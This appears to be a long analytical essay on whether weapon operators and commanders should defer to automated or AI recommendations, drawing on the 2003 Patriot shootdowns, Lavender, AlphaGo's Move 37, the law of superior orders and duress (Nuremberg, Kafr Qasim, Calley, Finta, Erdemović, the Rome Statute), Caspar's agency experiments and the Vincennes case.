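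A mandate may endanger people who gain nothing from it. Everyone aboard an airliner benefits when all pilots follow their advisories. Friendly aircrew benefit somewhat from a Patriot battery that protects their base, but civilians flying past do not. If the misclassified aircraft in the invented example carried 100 people each instead of two, the break-even value of p would fall to about one in 2,400.

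A rule to defer that reduces total deaths may still be unjustified if it increases the risk to civilians. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, argues that a force may not use autonomous weapons to reduce the risk to its own troops by increasing it for people who are not liable to attack. In Simpson's view, the risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be from a force without such weapons, and as low as is technologically feasible. This principle would rule out a mandate that saved 25 soldiers by killing 12 airline passengers.

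The case for deference is weaker still when cancelling an attack would not put anyone in immediate danger, as in the attacks on people at home that the Israeli officers described. Their account of Lavender implies an error rate, p, of about 10%.

### "Unpredictable brilliance"

Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a broader argument for deferring to military AI. It begins with a 2016 match of the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move shocked the expert commentators, and Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later commentators thought the move had won the game.

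Simpson expects AI that advises military headquarters to show the same "unpredictable brilliance". It might recommend sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. This looks dangerous by ordinary standards, and the AI's reasons may be hidden. A commander who rejects every such plan loses much of the system's advantage, but accepting them all may get soldiers killed.

Simpson argues that the commander can judge a surprising plan only by the system's general reliability, for which the institutions that tested and approved it are mainly responsible. If she uses the system as they have directed, she deserves neither blame for a bad outcome nor praise for a good one. Any blame falls more on those who authorised the system, although there may be nobody to blame if they weighed the risks properly. Simpson concludes that commanders have a duty to comply if it is known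 within the force that the AI's plans achieve campaign objectives better and with less risk to troops and civilians.

Simpson's duty to comply is sound if its condition holds, but commanders may seldom be able to know that it does. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself, and each game had a clear result. War provides nothing comparable. Simpson himself says that exercises cannot fully stand in for combat because "the enemy has a vote", and that nobody can learn afterwards how the rejected plan would have turned out.

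A system's overall reliability may also be the wrong figure for judging a surprising recommendation. Suppose that 950 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are good, that 100 are surprising, and that all 50 bad ones are among the surprising ones. The system is 95% reliable overall but only 50% reliable when its recommendations are surprising. Testers could measure this second figure and report it to commanders. Until they do, a commander's surprise may be a useful sign that a recommendation is bad.

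The argument applies even less well to an air-defence console. AlphaGo's move was a strategic choice whose value became clear later, while a Patriot classification is a claim about what an object is. If the system classifies a Tornado jet as a missile, it is wrong, however sophisticated its reasoning, and an operator who doubts the classification can sometimes check the object's speed or course. Simpson's case for excusing the operator is stronger when she has no time to check. He imagines a defence against drone swarms that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, with an operator holding down a button to approve the strikes. She is in the loop, but he doubts that she is responsible for the mistakes, and he thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for them.

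Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility stays with the commander. He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to firing on an unverified report. A reliable system can fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and he blames the person who relied on its certification without considering the context. But he also thinks that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a less discriminating human process may be accepting avoidable harm.

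The two views overlap. Filler allows a commander to exercise judgment in advance by setting the limits within which a system acts. Simpson excuses a commander only if the commander has confirmed that the context suits the system. Filler's demand that people question the system is reasonable in a headquarters with an hour to plan, but an operator with ten seconds usually cannot meet it. On either view, someone above the Patriot crews should have asked whether a rule suited to missile raids also suited the airspace over Iraq in 2003.

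### What the rule does to the operator's blame

An operator who follows a justified rule despite an ordinary doubt is justified in firing, so she has done nothing wrong that needs an excuse, even if the aircraft turns out to be friendly. When nine in ten overrides are mistakes, holding fire fails the benefit test for a reasonable alternative.

If an operator has unusually clear evidence that a track is friendly, a justified rule to defer no longer makes it right for her to fire. A commander can have good reason to forbid overriding in general, but this does not give the operator good reason to shoot at an aircraft that she can see climbing away. If she fired, she would need an excuse, perhaps that she had no time to take in the display or that the penalty for disobedience was too severe. If the rule made an exception for such evidence and she ignored the exception, she would probably be to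 blame.

An operator's superiors cannot make firing right merely by issuing an unjustified rule. But operators seldom know p or the test results behind a rule. An operator who reasonably believes that the rule saves lives has an excuse, and we must then ask whether whoever wrote or approved it is to blame. Her excuse weakens if she learns that the rule no longer fits the conditions. She may then have to appeal to the consequences of disobeying it as her excuse.

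The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had an excuse of this kind. Their training to trust the system did not suit the conditions, but as far as is known, nobody had told them how often the system might be wrong. A narrower rule could have required deference for ballistic missiles and independent confirmation for anti-radiation missiles, which is how the computer had classified the Tornado. That rule might have saved the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18, which the batteries seem to have mistaken for a ballistic missile.

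## Deference compared with obedience to superior orders

An operator who fires because of a rule to trust the system can plead that she was following superior orders. Courts dealt with this defence long before automated weapons existed, and most now accept it only within limits. Unlike the soldiers in the leading cases, who could see the people they were harming, an air-defence operator sees a symbol that a computer has chosen.

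### The defence from Nuremberg to the Rome Statute

The Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, rejected the defence of superior orders. It provided that a defendant's acting under orders "shall not free him from responsibility, but may be considered in mitigation of punishment", as Grimal and Pollard quote in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. The judges, however, described the true test in their judgment as "whether moral choice was in fact possible", which is close to asking whether the defendant had a reasonable alternative.

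In 1948 the judges of an American court at Nuremberg wrote in the High Command case, a trial of senior German officers, that subordinates need not screen orders for doubtful points of law. A soldier may presume that someone has already established that an order is legal, unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary. The US Department of Defense still cites this passage in its Law of War Manual, according to War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails*.

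National courts developed the test of manifest illegality, which denies the defence to anyone who obeys an order that any ordinary soldier would recognise as illegal. An early case arose in Israel after border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim on 29 October 1956. Commanders had brought a curfew forward at short notice and ordered the police to shoot anyone who broke it. The victims were coming home from work and had not heard of the change. In neighbouring villages, officers under the same order let latecomers go home. A military court wrote that a warning flies like a black flag above a manifestly unlawful order, and it convicted eight of the policemen.

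The American lieutenant William Calley claimed that his captain had ordered the killing of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 people, and the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973. Under the American rule, orders are no defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known they were unlawful. War on the Rocks quotes the court's finding that the order Calley described was "palpably illegal", however ignorant or intelligent he was.

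In the main Canadian case, prosecutors accused Imre Finta, a former captain in the Hungarian gendarmerie, of helping to confine and deport 8,617 Jews from Szeged in 1944. A jury acquitted him, and in 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict by four votes to three. The majority accepted the manifest-illegality test but added that even a manifestly unlawful order may excuse someone who had no moral choice but to obey. That exception covers soldiers who act under serious threats, so it overlaps with duress.

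Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, now sets out the defence of superior orders for that court. A defendant who committed a crime under orders is relieved of responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey the government or superior who gave the order, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

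Australian soldiers charged with service offences face a stricter test. The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 protects those who obeyed an unlawful order only if they "did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known" that it was unlawful. The Australian legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro applies the Act to military AI in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (2023). An experienced officer with time to think should recognise that an order is unlawful in some cases where this is not plain to every soldier. An officer who obeyed such an order might have a defence under Article 33 but not under the Australian Act.

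### What the operator is obeying

A machine's recommendation is not an order. The defence in Article 33 requires an obligation to obey a government or a superior, and a computer is neither. Spadaro makes a related point about commanders in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Their responsibility for subordinates depends on a relationship between individuals, which is different from control over a weapon. If a weapon cannot be a subordinate in the chain of command, it cannot be a superior either. If the operator is obeying an order, that order is the standing rule to act on the recommendation. Similarly, when a fire alarm sounds, the building owner's rules may require people to leave, but the alarm itself does not order them to.

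Grimal and Pollard use "doctrine" and "rules of engagement" interchangeably, but the two differ in legal force. In the US forces, doctrine is official advice. An operator who fires because a manual recommends automatic operation has no legal obligation to fire, so she does not meet the first condition of Article 33. She meets it only if a commander has turned the advice into an order or a binding unit procedure.

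Some countries treat rules of engagement as guidance and others as lawful commands, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). American rules have the force of orders, but even a binding rule can leave the operator a choice. If a rule only permits her to fire on tracks that meet certain criteria, she cannot plead that it required her to fire.

The rules under which the crew shot down the Tornado seem to have been permissive in this way. Cole and colleagues also note that forces do not use rules of engagement to give tactical instructions. An instruction about how far to trust a radar's classification is therefore more likely to appear in a unit procedure, which outsiders will rarely see.

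Training is harder to classify as an order, because an instructor who teaches crews to trust the system has not ordered them to fire on a particular occasion. But in 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, told service members to follow their rules of engagement, procedures and training because, he said, officials had reviewed these for consistency with the law of war (Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*). An American operator could cite this advice to show that she had good reason to think her training was lawful, even if a court would not call the training an order.

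An armed force that only encourages deference therefore gives its operators less protection under this defence than one that orders it. The two Patriot shootdowns illustrate the difference. As far as is known, nobody outside the battery ordered the crew that shot down the Tornado to fire, so they would have had to rely on their training and on having permission to fire. In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot crews were obeying a human superior at a command centre, whether the order was to launch or only to ready the launchers.

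### Why an operator seldom has a duty to refuse

Suppose that the standing rule is a binding order. The manifest-illegality test will still seldom require an operator to refuse it, for reasons that can be set out in steps:

1. A soldier has a duty to refuse an order only if she knows that it is unlawful or if its illegality is manifest.
2. A rule to trust the system is not unlawful on its face.
3. If a particular engagement under the rule is unlawful, that is because of some fact about the target, for instance that it is an airliner.
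4. The operator does not know this fact, and under the rule she has to rely on the machine to establish it.
5. She therefore has no duty to refuse, either when she receives the rule or when she applies it.

The second step holds for most rules a commander might plausibly write. A rule to trust the system can save lives, and an operator usually cannot tell whether hers does. A rule to fire on every recommendation, even when the crew can see that the target is an airliner, would be manifestly unlawful, but a commander is unlikely to word a rule that way.

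A rule that discourages checking when there is time to check is a harder case. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Grimal and Pollard find that Germany's manual requires commanders to verify every target, while a US Navy handbook requires "all reasonable precautions". The hasty approvals that Israeli officers described in their account of Lavender are hard to reconcile with the duty to verify if the officers could have taken longer. But a practice can be unlawful without being manifestly so, and a junior officer who knows that the army has checked a sample of the system's output may see nothing illegal in approving targets quickly.

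In July 2023 the Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its Law of War Manual. US personnel must now treat people and objects as civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) criticises the change. A rule to trust the machine's classification gives an operator a reason to regard the presumption as rebutted, because the classification is itself available information, even though the presumption seems to favour an operator who has doubts. According to The Debrief, the same update allows personnel to act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time" when time is limited.

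The fourth step fails when the operator has good evidence of her own. If she has clearly seen a track turn and climb away on her screen, she has seen the decisive fact herself. An order to fire on it anyway would begin to resemble the one at Kafr Qasim, where the police could see that they were shooting at people coming home from work. Mere suspicion would not be enough, because an order is not manifestly unlawful if its illegality depends on something the soldier only half believes.

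International law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to carry them out, so an operator may lawfully hold fire. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that this freedom to hold back is fundamental to human dignity, and on that ground they object even to autonomous weapons that comply with the law better than people do. A mandate to defer takes away much of the same freedom by turning a permission into a duty. Their objection is strongest for planned attacks, where an officer might spare a lawful target out of mercy. It has less bearing on a Patriot operator who doubts a classification, since she would hold fire because there may be no missile, not out of mercy.

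### Mistakes of fact

Most operators who shoot down the wrong aircraft would not need the superior-orders defence, which is for people who knew what they were doing but did not know that it was illegal. An operator who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile has made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, this excludes criminal responsibility if it means that the defendant lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. The war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to direct the attack at civilians, so an operator who honestly believes that an airliner is a missile has not committed that crime, whether or not anyone ordered her to fire.

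Friendly-fire deaths are even less likely to be war crimes. The law of war mainly protects civilians and enemy fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight, and it has few rules about attacks on a force's own side. The three airmen killed in 2003 were combatants in the same coalition as the crews, so neither shootdown looks like a war crime.

A crew in this position is more likely to face national charges such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. An honest mistake is an answer to a charge of negligence only if it was also reasonable. The rule to defer is evidence in the operator's favour, because it was more reasonable for her to believe the system's classification if her superiors had told her it was reliable and trained her to accept its classifications. Crews who lacked a binding order can also use this evidence, since an instruction in a manual or a classroom remark counts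 too. Central Command seems to have reasoned this way when it found no negligence in the Tornado case.

The superior-orders defence matters more for an operator who had serious doubts and fired anyway. She cannot say she believed the track was a missile, only that she did not know. If a prosecutor argued that she had recklessly risked killing the people aboard, she would have to rely on the order. An operator who never looked at the evidence could therefore be in a stronger legal position than one who looked and began to doubt, unless the law expects operators to look at it.

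### A duty to verify

Walker-Munro argues for an expectation of this kind. His article begins with a scenario from the Australian War College in which an air force pilot relies on sensor data and AI assessments that lead to an unlawful order to attack. In a shorter version of the argument, he says that the duty to disobey will remain when autonomous systems arrive but will "mutate". Soldiers will have to learn how a system interprets information and makes recommendations, and they must be able to take reasonable steps to validate its recommendations before acting on them, for example by comparing them with satellite images or observations from the ground. In his view, a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance.

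The argument extends duties that some soldiers already have. Under Australian doctrine, a soldier who receives an ambiguous order must seek clarification and, if she cannot get it, must follow the law of armed conflict. Italian military law also includes a duty to review orders, which *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) discusses alongside the rule on manifestly criminal orders. Walker-Munro applies the same questioning attitude to the information behind an order. This partly answers the problem of hidden facts, because an operator who could have discovered a fact by checking cannot simply plead ignorance of it.

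In an emergency, verification may have to be very brief. Walker-Munro accepts that the duty depends on a soldier's rank and experience and on whether there is an emergency, but he does not say how much checking is enough when a missile may be seconds away. The Tornado crew did check, but the lack of an IFF reply misled them. In the F/A-18 case, the missiles reportedly launched before anyone could check the object's speed. Alpha Battery's officers had more time, and if they did examine the second jet's flight data despite orders to launch, they came close to what Walker-Munro recommends.

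An operator can therefore meet a duty to verify within seconds only if her force has given her a quick, practised check that does not depend on the same faulty information as the weapon, since she cannot invent one at the console. She is open to blame if she has such a check and does not use it. If she has none, the failure occurred earlier, and she can share responsibility for it only to the extent that she could have asked for a check.

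The operator might also refuse, before any target appears, to work with a system she distrusts. Grimal and Pollard describe two officers who refused work connected with the Iraq war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had declined to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the war. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant who refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006, left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Both men objected to the war itself, so neither case establishes whether a soldier may refuse to work at a console because she distrusts its software. German rules seem more favourable to her, since soldiers there should not carry out an order that has no use for the service or that they cannot reasonably be expected to execute.

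### Whether obedience removes moral blame

Courts accept the superior-orders defence partly because armies need discipline, so succeeding with it in court does not settle whether an obedient operator is morally to blame. Philosophers have mostly discussed moral blame for obeying orders in the case of soldiers who fight in an unjust war.

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund argues that obedience can make a soldier's act right even when the order is mistaken. He compares the soldier to a jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent. If a fair trial convicted the prisoner, the jailer should not release him because of that belief. Similarly, a soldier may be bound by a mistaken order if a legitimate authority made the mistake honestly, using procedures that are reasonably good at reaching the truth.

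Jeff McMahan rejects this conclusion in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that killing innocent people does not become permissible because an institution imposes a duty to obey. A soldier who obeys may have an excuse, such as ignorance or duress, but has still acted wrongly. McMahan also thinks the seriousness of killing requires soldiers to take more care over whether they are right. Part of the dispute is verbal, since he distinguishes acts justified by the facts from acts justified only by the person's evidence.

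The disagreement makes little difference to an operator who has no doubts and no reason to have any. On Estlund's view she may have acted rightly, and on McMahan's she acted wrongly but has an excuse, so neither would blame her. It matters more for the reluctant operator, who suspects that the track is friendly. If the rule came from a good procedure, Estlund's argument suggests that she should set her suspicion aside. On McMahan's account, the rule is at most evidence about whether the track is a missile, and she must weigh it against what she can see.

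Estlund's comparison with a trial works better for a specific order than for a standing rule. A jury hears evidence about the particular defendant, but whoever writes a rule to trust the system never sees the particular track. Only the computer has assessed that track, and the operator doubts its reliability. The procedure behind the rule must also be sound, and the Army's apparent failure to act on reports of false tracks in 2003 suggests that it was not using its best evidence. McMahan's verdict of an excused wrong therefore fits the 2003 shootdowns better. A rule based on good test data could still bind an operator who has only ordinary doubts, but it would do so because following it saves lives.

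In *Obeying Orders* (1998), the legal scholar Mark Osiel argues that the manifest-illegality test excuses too much, because it covers only flagrant crimes. He would excuse soldiers only if their mistakes about an order's legality were reasonable, a standard close to the Australian one. He argues that modern armies already rely on junior soldiers to use their judgment in combat, so the law can expect them to use it on orders as well.

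The training of Patriot crews in 2003 discouraged questions, so they were much less prepared to question what they were told than the soldiers Osiel has in mind. Even under his standard, most of them would probably be excused, because it was reasonable to believe their instructors. His proposal would matter more for experienced officers who had seen the system fail.

### Experiments on acting under orders

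In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65% of volunteers gave another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Some people who obey a harmful order say that the act did not feel like their own. But *Obedience induces agentic shifts* notes that people who have caused harm may try to avoid blame by claiming they felt little control.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues indirectly measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the delay as shorter if they pressed voluntarily than if something made them press. The researchers therefore take longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

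An experiment published in 2016 paired volunteers as "agent" and "victim". In one condition, the agent could choose whether to give the victim a painful shock for extra money. In the other, the experimenter told the agent whether to do it. Each key press produced a tone, whether or not it produced a shock, and agents estimated the delay between the press and the tone. Their estimates averaged 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 when they followed orders. These figures come from Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, which extended the work to the Belgian armed forces.

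The first of the two studies in the 2020 paper compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. Because people used the scale differently, the researchers expressed each estimate in standard deviations from that person's own average. The civilians' estimates rose from −0.17 when they chose freely to +0.11 under orders. The cadets' estimates did not differ significantly between the two conditions, because their sense of agency seemed weak even when they chose freely (−0.03), not because it stayed strong under orders. It made no difference whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

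The researchers also recorded the brain's early electrical response to the tone, as a measure of how strongly people process the results of their actions. The response was smaller under orders in both groups, at 7.1 microvolts compared with 9.2 without orders.

The second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The privates and first-year cadets showed no significant difference between the two conditions. The senior cadets' brain response was larger than the privates' in both conditions (10.9 and 10.7 microvolts, compared with 7.8 and 6.9).

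Caspar and colleagues suggest that training people to obey weakens their sense of agency and that training them to be accountable may restore it. The evidence is tentative because they compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training. The senior cadets also had far more education than the privates, which can affect the brain response. Another experiment found that the time-estimate measure depended partly on whether the action's result was good or bad (*Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*).

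None of these experiments involved a machine's recommendation, but automation may have a similar effect. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased. An operator who follows a standing rule to trust a machine might experience both effects.

A weaker feeling of agency does not by itself excuse a person, because blame depends on what she knew and could fairly have been asked to do. A change of 59 milliseconds in a time estimate, or a smaller response to a tone, does not show that she could not have refused. Caspar's volunteers knew which key gave the shock. Almost none of them disobeyed, so the team could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people resist bad orders.

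If weak felt agency were an excuse, it would also excuse far too many people. The privates and first-year cadets would have a partial excuse for choices that nobody ordered them to make. So would people who give orders, since *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) found that their sense of agency also fell when they had someone else deliver the shock. A commander and an operator could then both escape blame for the same shootdown because neither felt fully responsible. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians even when they helped others by disobeying orders, but that is no reason to give them less credit.

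The findings would bear more on blame if following orders also made people worse at noticing signs of error. An operator whose training had made her less attentive to a track's speed would have a better excuse than one who merely felt detached, because she would have been less able to recognise that something was wrong. Testing whether orders have this effect would require an experiment in which people under orders had to spot a machine's mistakes.

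## Deference compared with duress, and the price of overriding

An operator who doubts a recommendation, and has time to act on her doubt, may still fire because she is afraid of what her force will do to her if she doesn't. She can't plead ignorance, so her excuse has to be that the consequences of overriding would have been too severe for her. Criminal law recognises a similar excuse, duress, when the accused acted because of a threat so grave that they could not be expected to resist it. The threats that weapon crews face from their own side are almost never that grave.

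### Duress in the Rome Statute

Article 31(1)(d), as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, excludes criminal responsibility if four conditions hold:

1. Someone faced a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. This can be the defendant or another person.
2. The threat caused the defendant's conduct.
3. The defendant acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat.
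4. The defendant did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she was trying to avoid.

In duress, the threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control. An incoming missile is such a circumstance, but an operator who fires because she believes one is coming would naturally plead self-defence or mistake of fact, since she thinks she is destroying the threat itself. Duress would matter to an operator who suspects that the track is harmless but fires because she fears what her superiors will do to her if she doesn't.

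A lost promotion or a reprimand fails the first condition because it threatens her career and not her body. A court-martial can send her to prison, but prison is not death or serious bodily harm, and the trial would be weeks or months away. The fourth condition is also hard to meet with these penalties, since killing two airmen is a much greater harm than a reprimand. American courts-martial apply a similar test to duress. The accused must have reasonably feared immediate death or serious injury, and the defence is not available for killing an innocent person.

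### The Erdemović case

International judges have disagreed about whether even a threat of death excuses a soldier who kills innocent people. Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army when his unit shot about 1,200 men at the Branjevo farm, near Srebrenica, on 16 July 1995. That figure comes from *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), the appeal judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Erdemović recalled killing about 70 of the men himself, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*. He said that he had at first refused to take part and that his comrades had threatened to kill him on the spot.

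Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity and received ten years. On appeal, the judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997) summarises their opinions. Judges McDonald and Vohrah found no settled international rule, because civil-law countries generally allow the defence for murder and common-law countries generally don't. They therefore decided the point on policy. If threats could excuse killing, criminals could give their agents impunity by threatening them. They also thought it unacceptable to extend the defence to a trained fighter "whose job necessarily entails the occupational hazard of dying". Courts could instead be lenient in sentencing, and might even impose no punishment. Judge Li agreed that duress could only reduce the sentence.

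Judge Cassese, dissenting, reasoned that the general rule on duress applied, under strict conditions, because international law had no special rule for murder. Judge Stephen agreed on this point, and traced the common-law position to the idea that a person should die rather than kill someone innocent. That idea assumes that the person's death would save the victim, but on Erdemović's account the men at the farm would have died whatever he did.

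The judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime, and in March 1998 the new judges sentenced him to five years in prison (ICTY's *Dražen Erdemović Sentenced to 5 Years of Imprisonment* (1998)). They accepted duress as a significant reason for leniency, along with his youth, his remorse and his help to prosecutors, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting.

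The Rome Statute, adopted four months after that sentence, makes no exception for killing in its duress defence. Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence Of Duress Inconsistent International Criminal Court Rulings*, argues that the judges' disagreement left open whether duress excuses a defendant who kills civilians to save his own life.

Neither side in Erdemović would help an operator who feared for her career, because even the dissenters required a threat to life or limb. The majority's worry about impunity applies to her with some force. If a penalty for disobedience excused whoever gave in to it, a commander could excuse his crews in advance by making the penalty harsher. Where an officer would launch the missile anyway, the reluctant operator's hesitation could save nobody, and Stephen's argument would help her, but only if someone had also threatened her life.

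### What an operator can lose by holding fire

Under American military law, an operator who breaks a binding rule requiring her to defer to an automated weapon risks up to six months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge, or two years and a dishonourable discharge if the rule is a general order. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer's command is five years' confinement, or death in wartime. If she holds fire and a real missile gets through, prosecutors could charge her with dereliction of duty. They might also consider misbehaviour before the enemy, which covers endangering a unit through disobedience or neglect and can also carry the death penalty.

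In practice, operators do not face execution for overriding a weapon. The last American soldier executed for a purely military offence was Eddie Slovik, whom the Army shot for desertion in 1945. A rule that only permits firing also would not support a disobedience charge against an operator who holds fire.

Her commander can penalize her more quickly than a court can, and with much less proof. He can take her off the console, withdraw her qualification, write a poor evaluation or issue a reprimand that ends her chances of promotion. If people die because she let a missile through, she will also have to live with that, among colleagues who may never forgive her. An operator who holds fire correctly may get no credit, because nothing happens.

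No such case from 2003 is on public record, so any estimate of how much crews fear these penalties is largely guesswork. The penalty an operator could reasonably expect is the one that matters for judging her blame. She has little excuse if she faces a maximum sentence that no court has passed in decades, and more if her commander has announced that the next person to hesitate will lose their post.

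### How much cost morality can ask her to bear

A threatened penalty too minor to count as legal duress might still reduce moral blame. On one plausible view, the more harm a person can expect to prevent, the more she must sacrifice to avoid killing wrongly. She may have to accept only a small inconvenience to avoid a remote risk of a minor injury, but a great loss to avoid a serious risk of killing many people. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must accept some extra danger to themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. If soldiers must risk their lives to protect civilians, they should presumably risk their promotions too.

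For a rough sense of scale, suppose a van driver will lose his job unless he takes a corner so fast that he has a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian. He has to slow down and lose the job, even though the expected harm is only a tenth of a death. Hardly anyone would excuse him for taking the corner at that speed.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a track is a civilian airliner carrying 150 people and a 90% chance that it is an armed drone that will kill four people on average if it gets through. She must decide whether to fire without time to check.

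- If she fires, the expected number of innocent deaths is 0.1 × 150 = 15.
- If she holds fire, the expected number is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

Holding fire saves about 11 lives on average, so she should do it, even though the drone will get through nine times in ten. When it does, her superiors will ask why she ignored the system, so she faces a 90% chance of whatever they do to people who let a drone through. If that is the loss of her post, the driver's case suggests she must accept it, since he has to give up his job for a benefit about a hundred times smaller. The threat of a few months in prison would probably not excuse her for firing either. If she is likely to be one of the drone's victims, the answer is much less clear, and people disagree about it in roughly the way the judges in Erdemović did.

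A 10% doubt doesn't always require her to hold fire. If the possible civilian aircraft carried only two people, firing would lead to 0.2 expected deaths and holding fire to 3.6. She should then fire, so it doesn't matter what she would have to sacrifice to hold fire. Now suppose an intelligence officer reviewing a planned attack is 10% sure that a house contains a family of six and not a militant, and nobody is in danger while he checks. Approving the attack adds 0.6 expected innocent deaths, and waiting adds none. He has to wait, even if he is reprimanded for missing his quota.

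This view is harder to apply when the harms are closer in size. There is no agreed way to weigh years in prison against lives, so it can rank harms but can't determine exactly where an excuse begins. It also treats a 10% chance of killing 150 people as equivalent to certainly killing 15, which some people will reject because in the first case the operator will most likely kill no civilians. A prison sentence may also harm others, such as the children of a single parent.

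An operator also can't do this arithmetic in fifteen seconds. Others can fairly expect her to treat "this could be an airliner" as a much stronger reason to wait than "this could be one of our drones", and not to let the risk of a bad evaluation outweigh either. If she fires only to protect her career, the threat to it may reduce her blame, particularly if she is young and her superiors have frightened her, but it will seldom remove it. All of this applies only if she has a reason to hold fire that is good enough to act on.

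### Punishing only one kind of mistake

A force may punish an operator who wrongly holds fire but not one who wrongly fires while following the rule. Let P be the penalty for holding fire against a real missile, F the penalty for firing on a friendly aircraft, and q the probability that the track is friendly. The operator's expected penalty is (1 − q)P if she holds fire and qF if she fires. When F is zero, holding fire has the higher expected penalty unless she is certain that the track is friendly. An operator who cared only about her own record would then fire even on the climbing track in the earlier example, which was 86% likely to be friendly.

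With both penalties in place, the same self-interested operator would hold fire when q is above P / (P + F). On the earlier figures, she ought to hold fire when q is above 20%, and her own interests would match that only if F were four times P. But a force that set penalties this way would ruin people for honest mistakes, which is unfair and could make crews hide evidence from investigators. It would do better to punish neither kind of honest mistake and to discipline operators who fire or hold fire carelessly, such as by never looking at the speed reading.

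The imbalance helps to explain why an operator fires, but it does not by itself excuse her. Her excuse depends on how severe P is compared with the deaths she could have prevented, and a reprimand is no more severe because the opposite mistake goes unpunished. More insidiously, the imbalance changes what she believes. Operators see which mistake ends careers and may conclude that their superiors know it to be the worse one. If people who hesitate also lose their posts, the crews who remain will be those who rarely doubt the system. An operator trained among them has a better excuse, but that excuse is again ignorance.

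### The Stark and the Vincennes

The US Navy treated the two mistakes differently in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but never fired. Navy investigators faulted the captain, Glenn Brindel, and Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the ship's combat centre that evening, for failing to defend the ship. The Navy relieved and reprimanded both men instead of court-martialling them, and both left the service.

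On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments.

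Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among 16 grounds for Captain Will Rogers's decision to fire, and also named it as one of the human factors at work. The attack changed what captains feared and also what their orders emphasised. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it had led to revised rules of engagement, which stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people".

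The inquiry doesn't establish that Rogers fired because he feared being punished as Brindel had been. It refers to the Stark "incident" without mentioning the discipline that followed, and the deaths of 37 sailors would have weighed on any captain. The Stark isn't in the published list of what Rogers recalled considering, although the censors removed one item. He also had immediate reasons to fear an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had moved F-14s to the airport the Airbus took off from, and the aircraft was not answering warnings.

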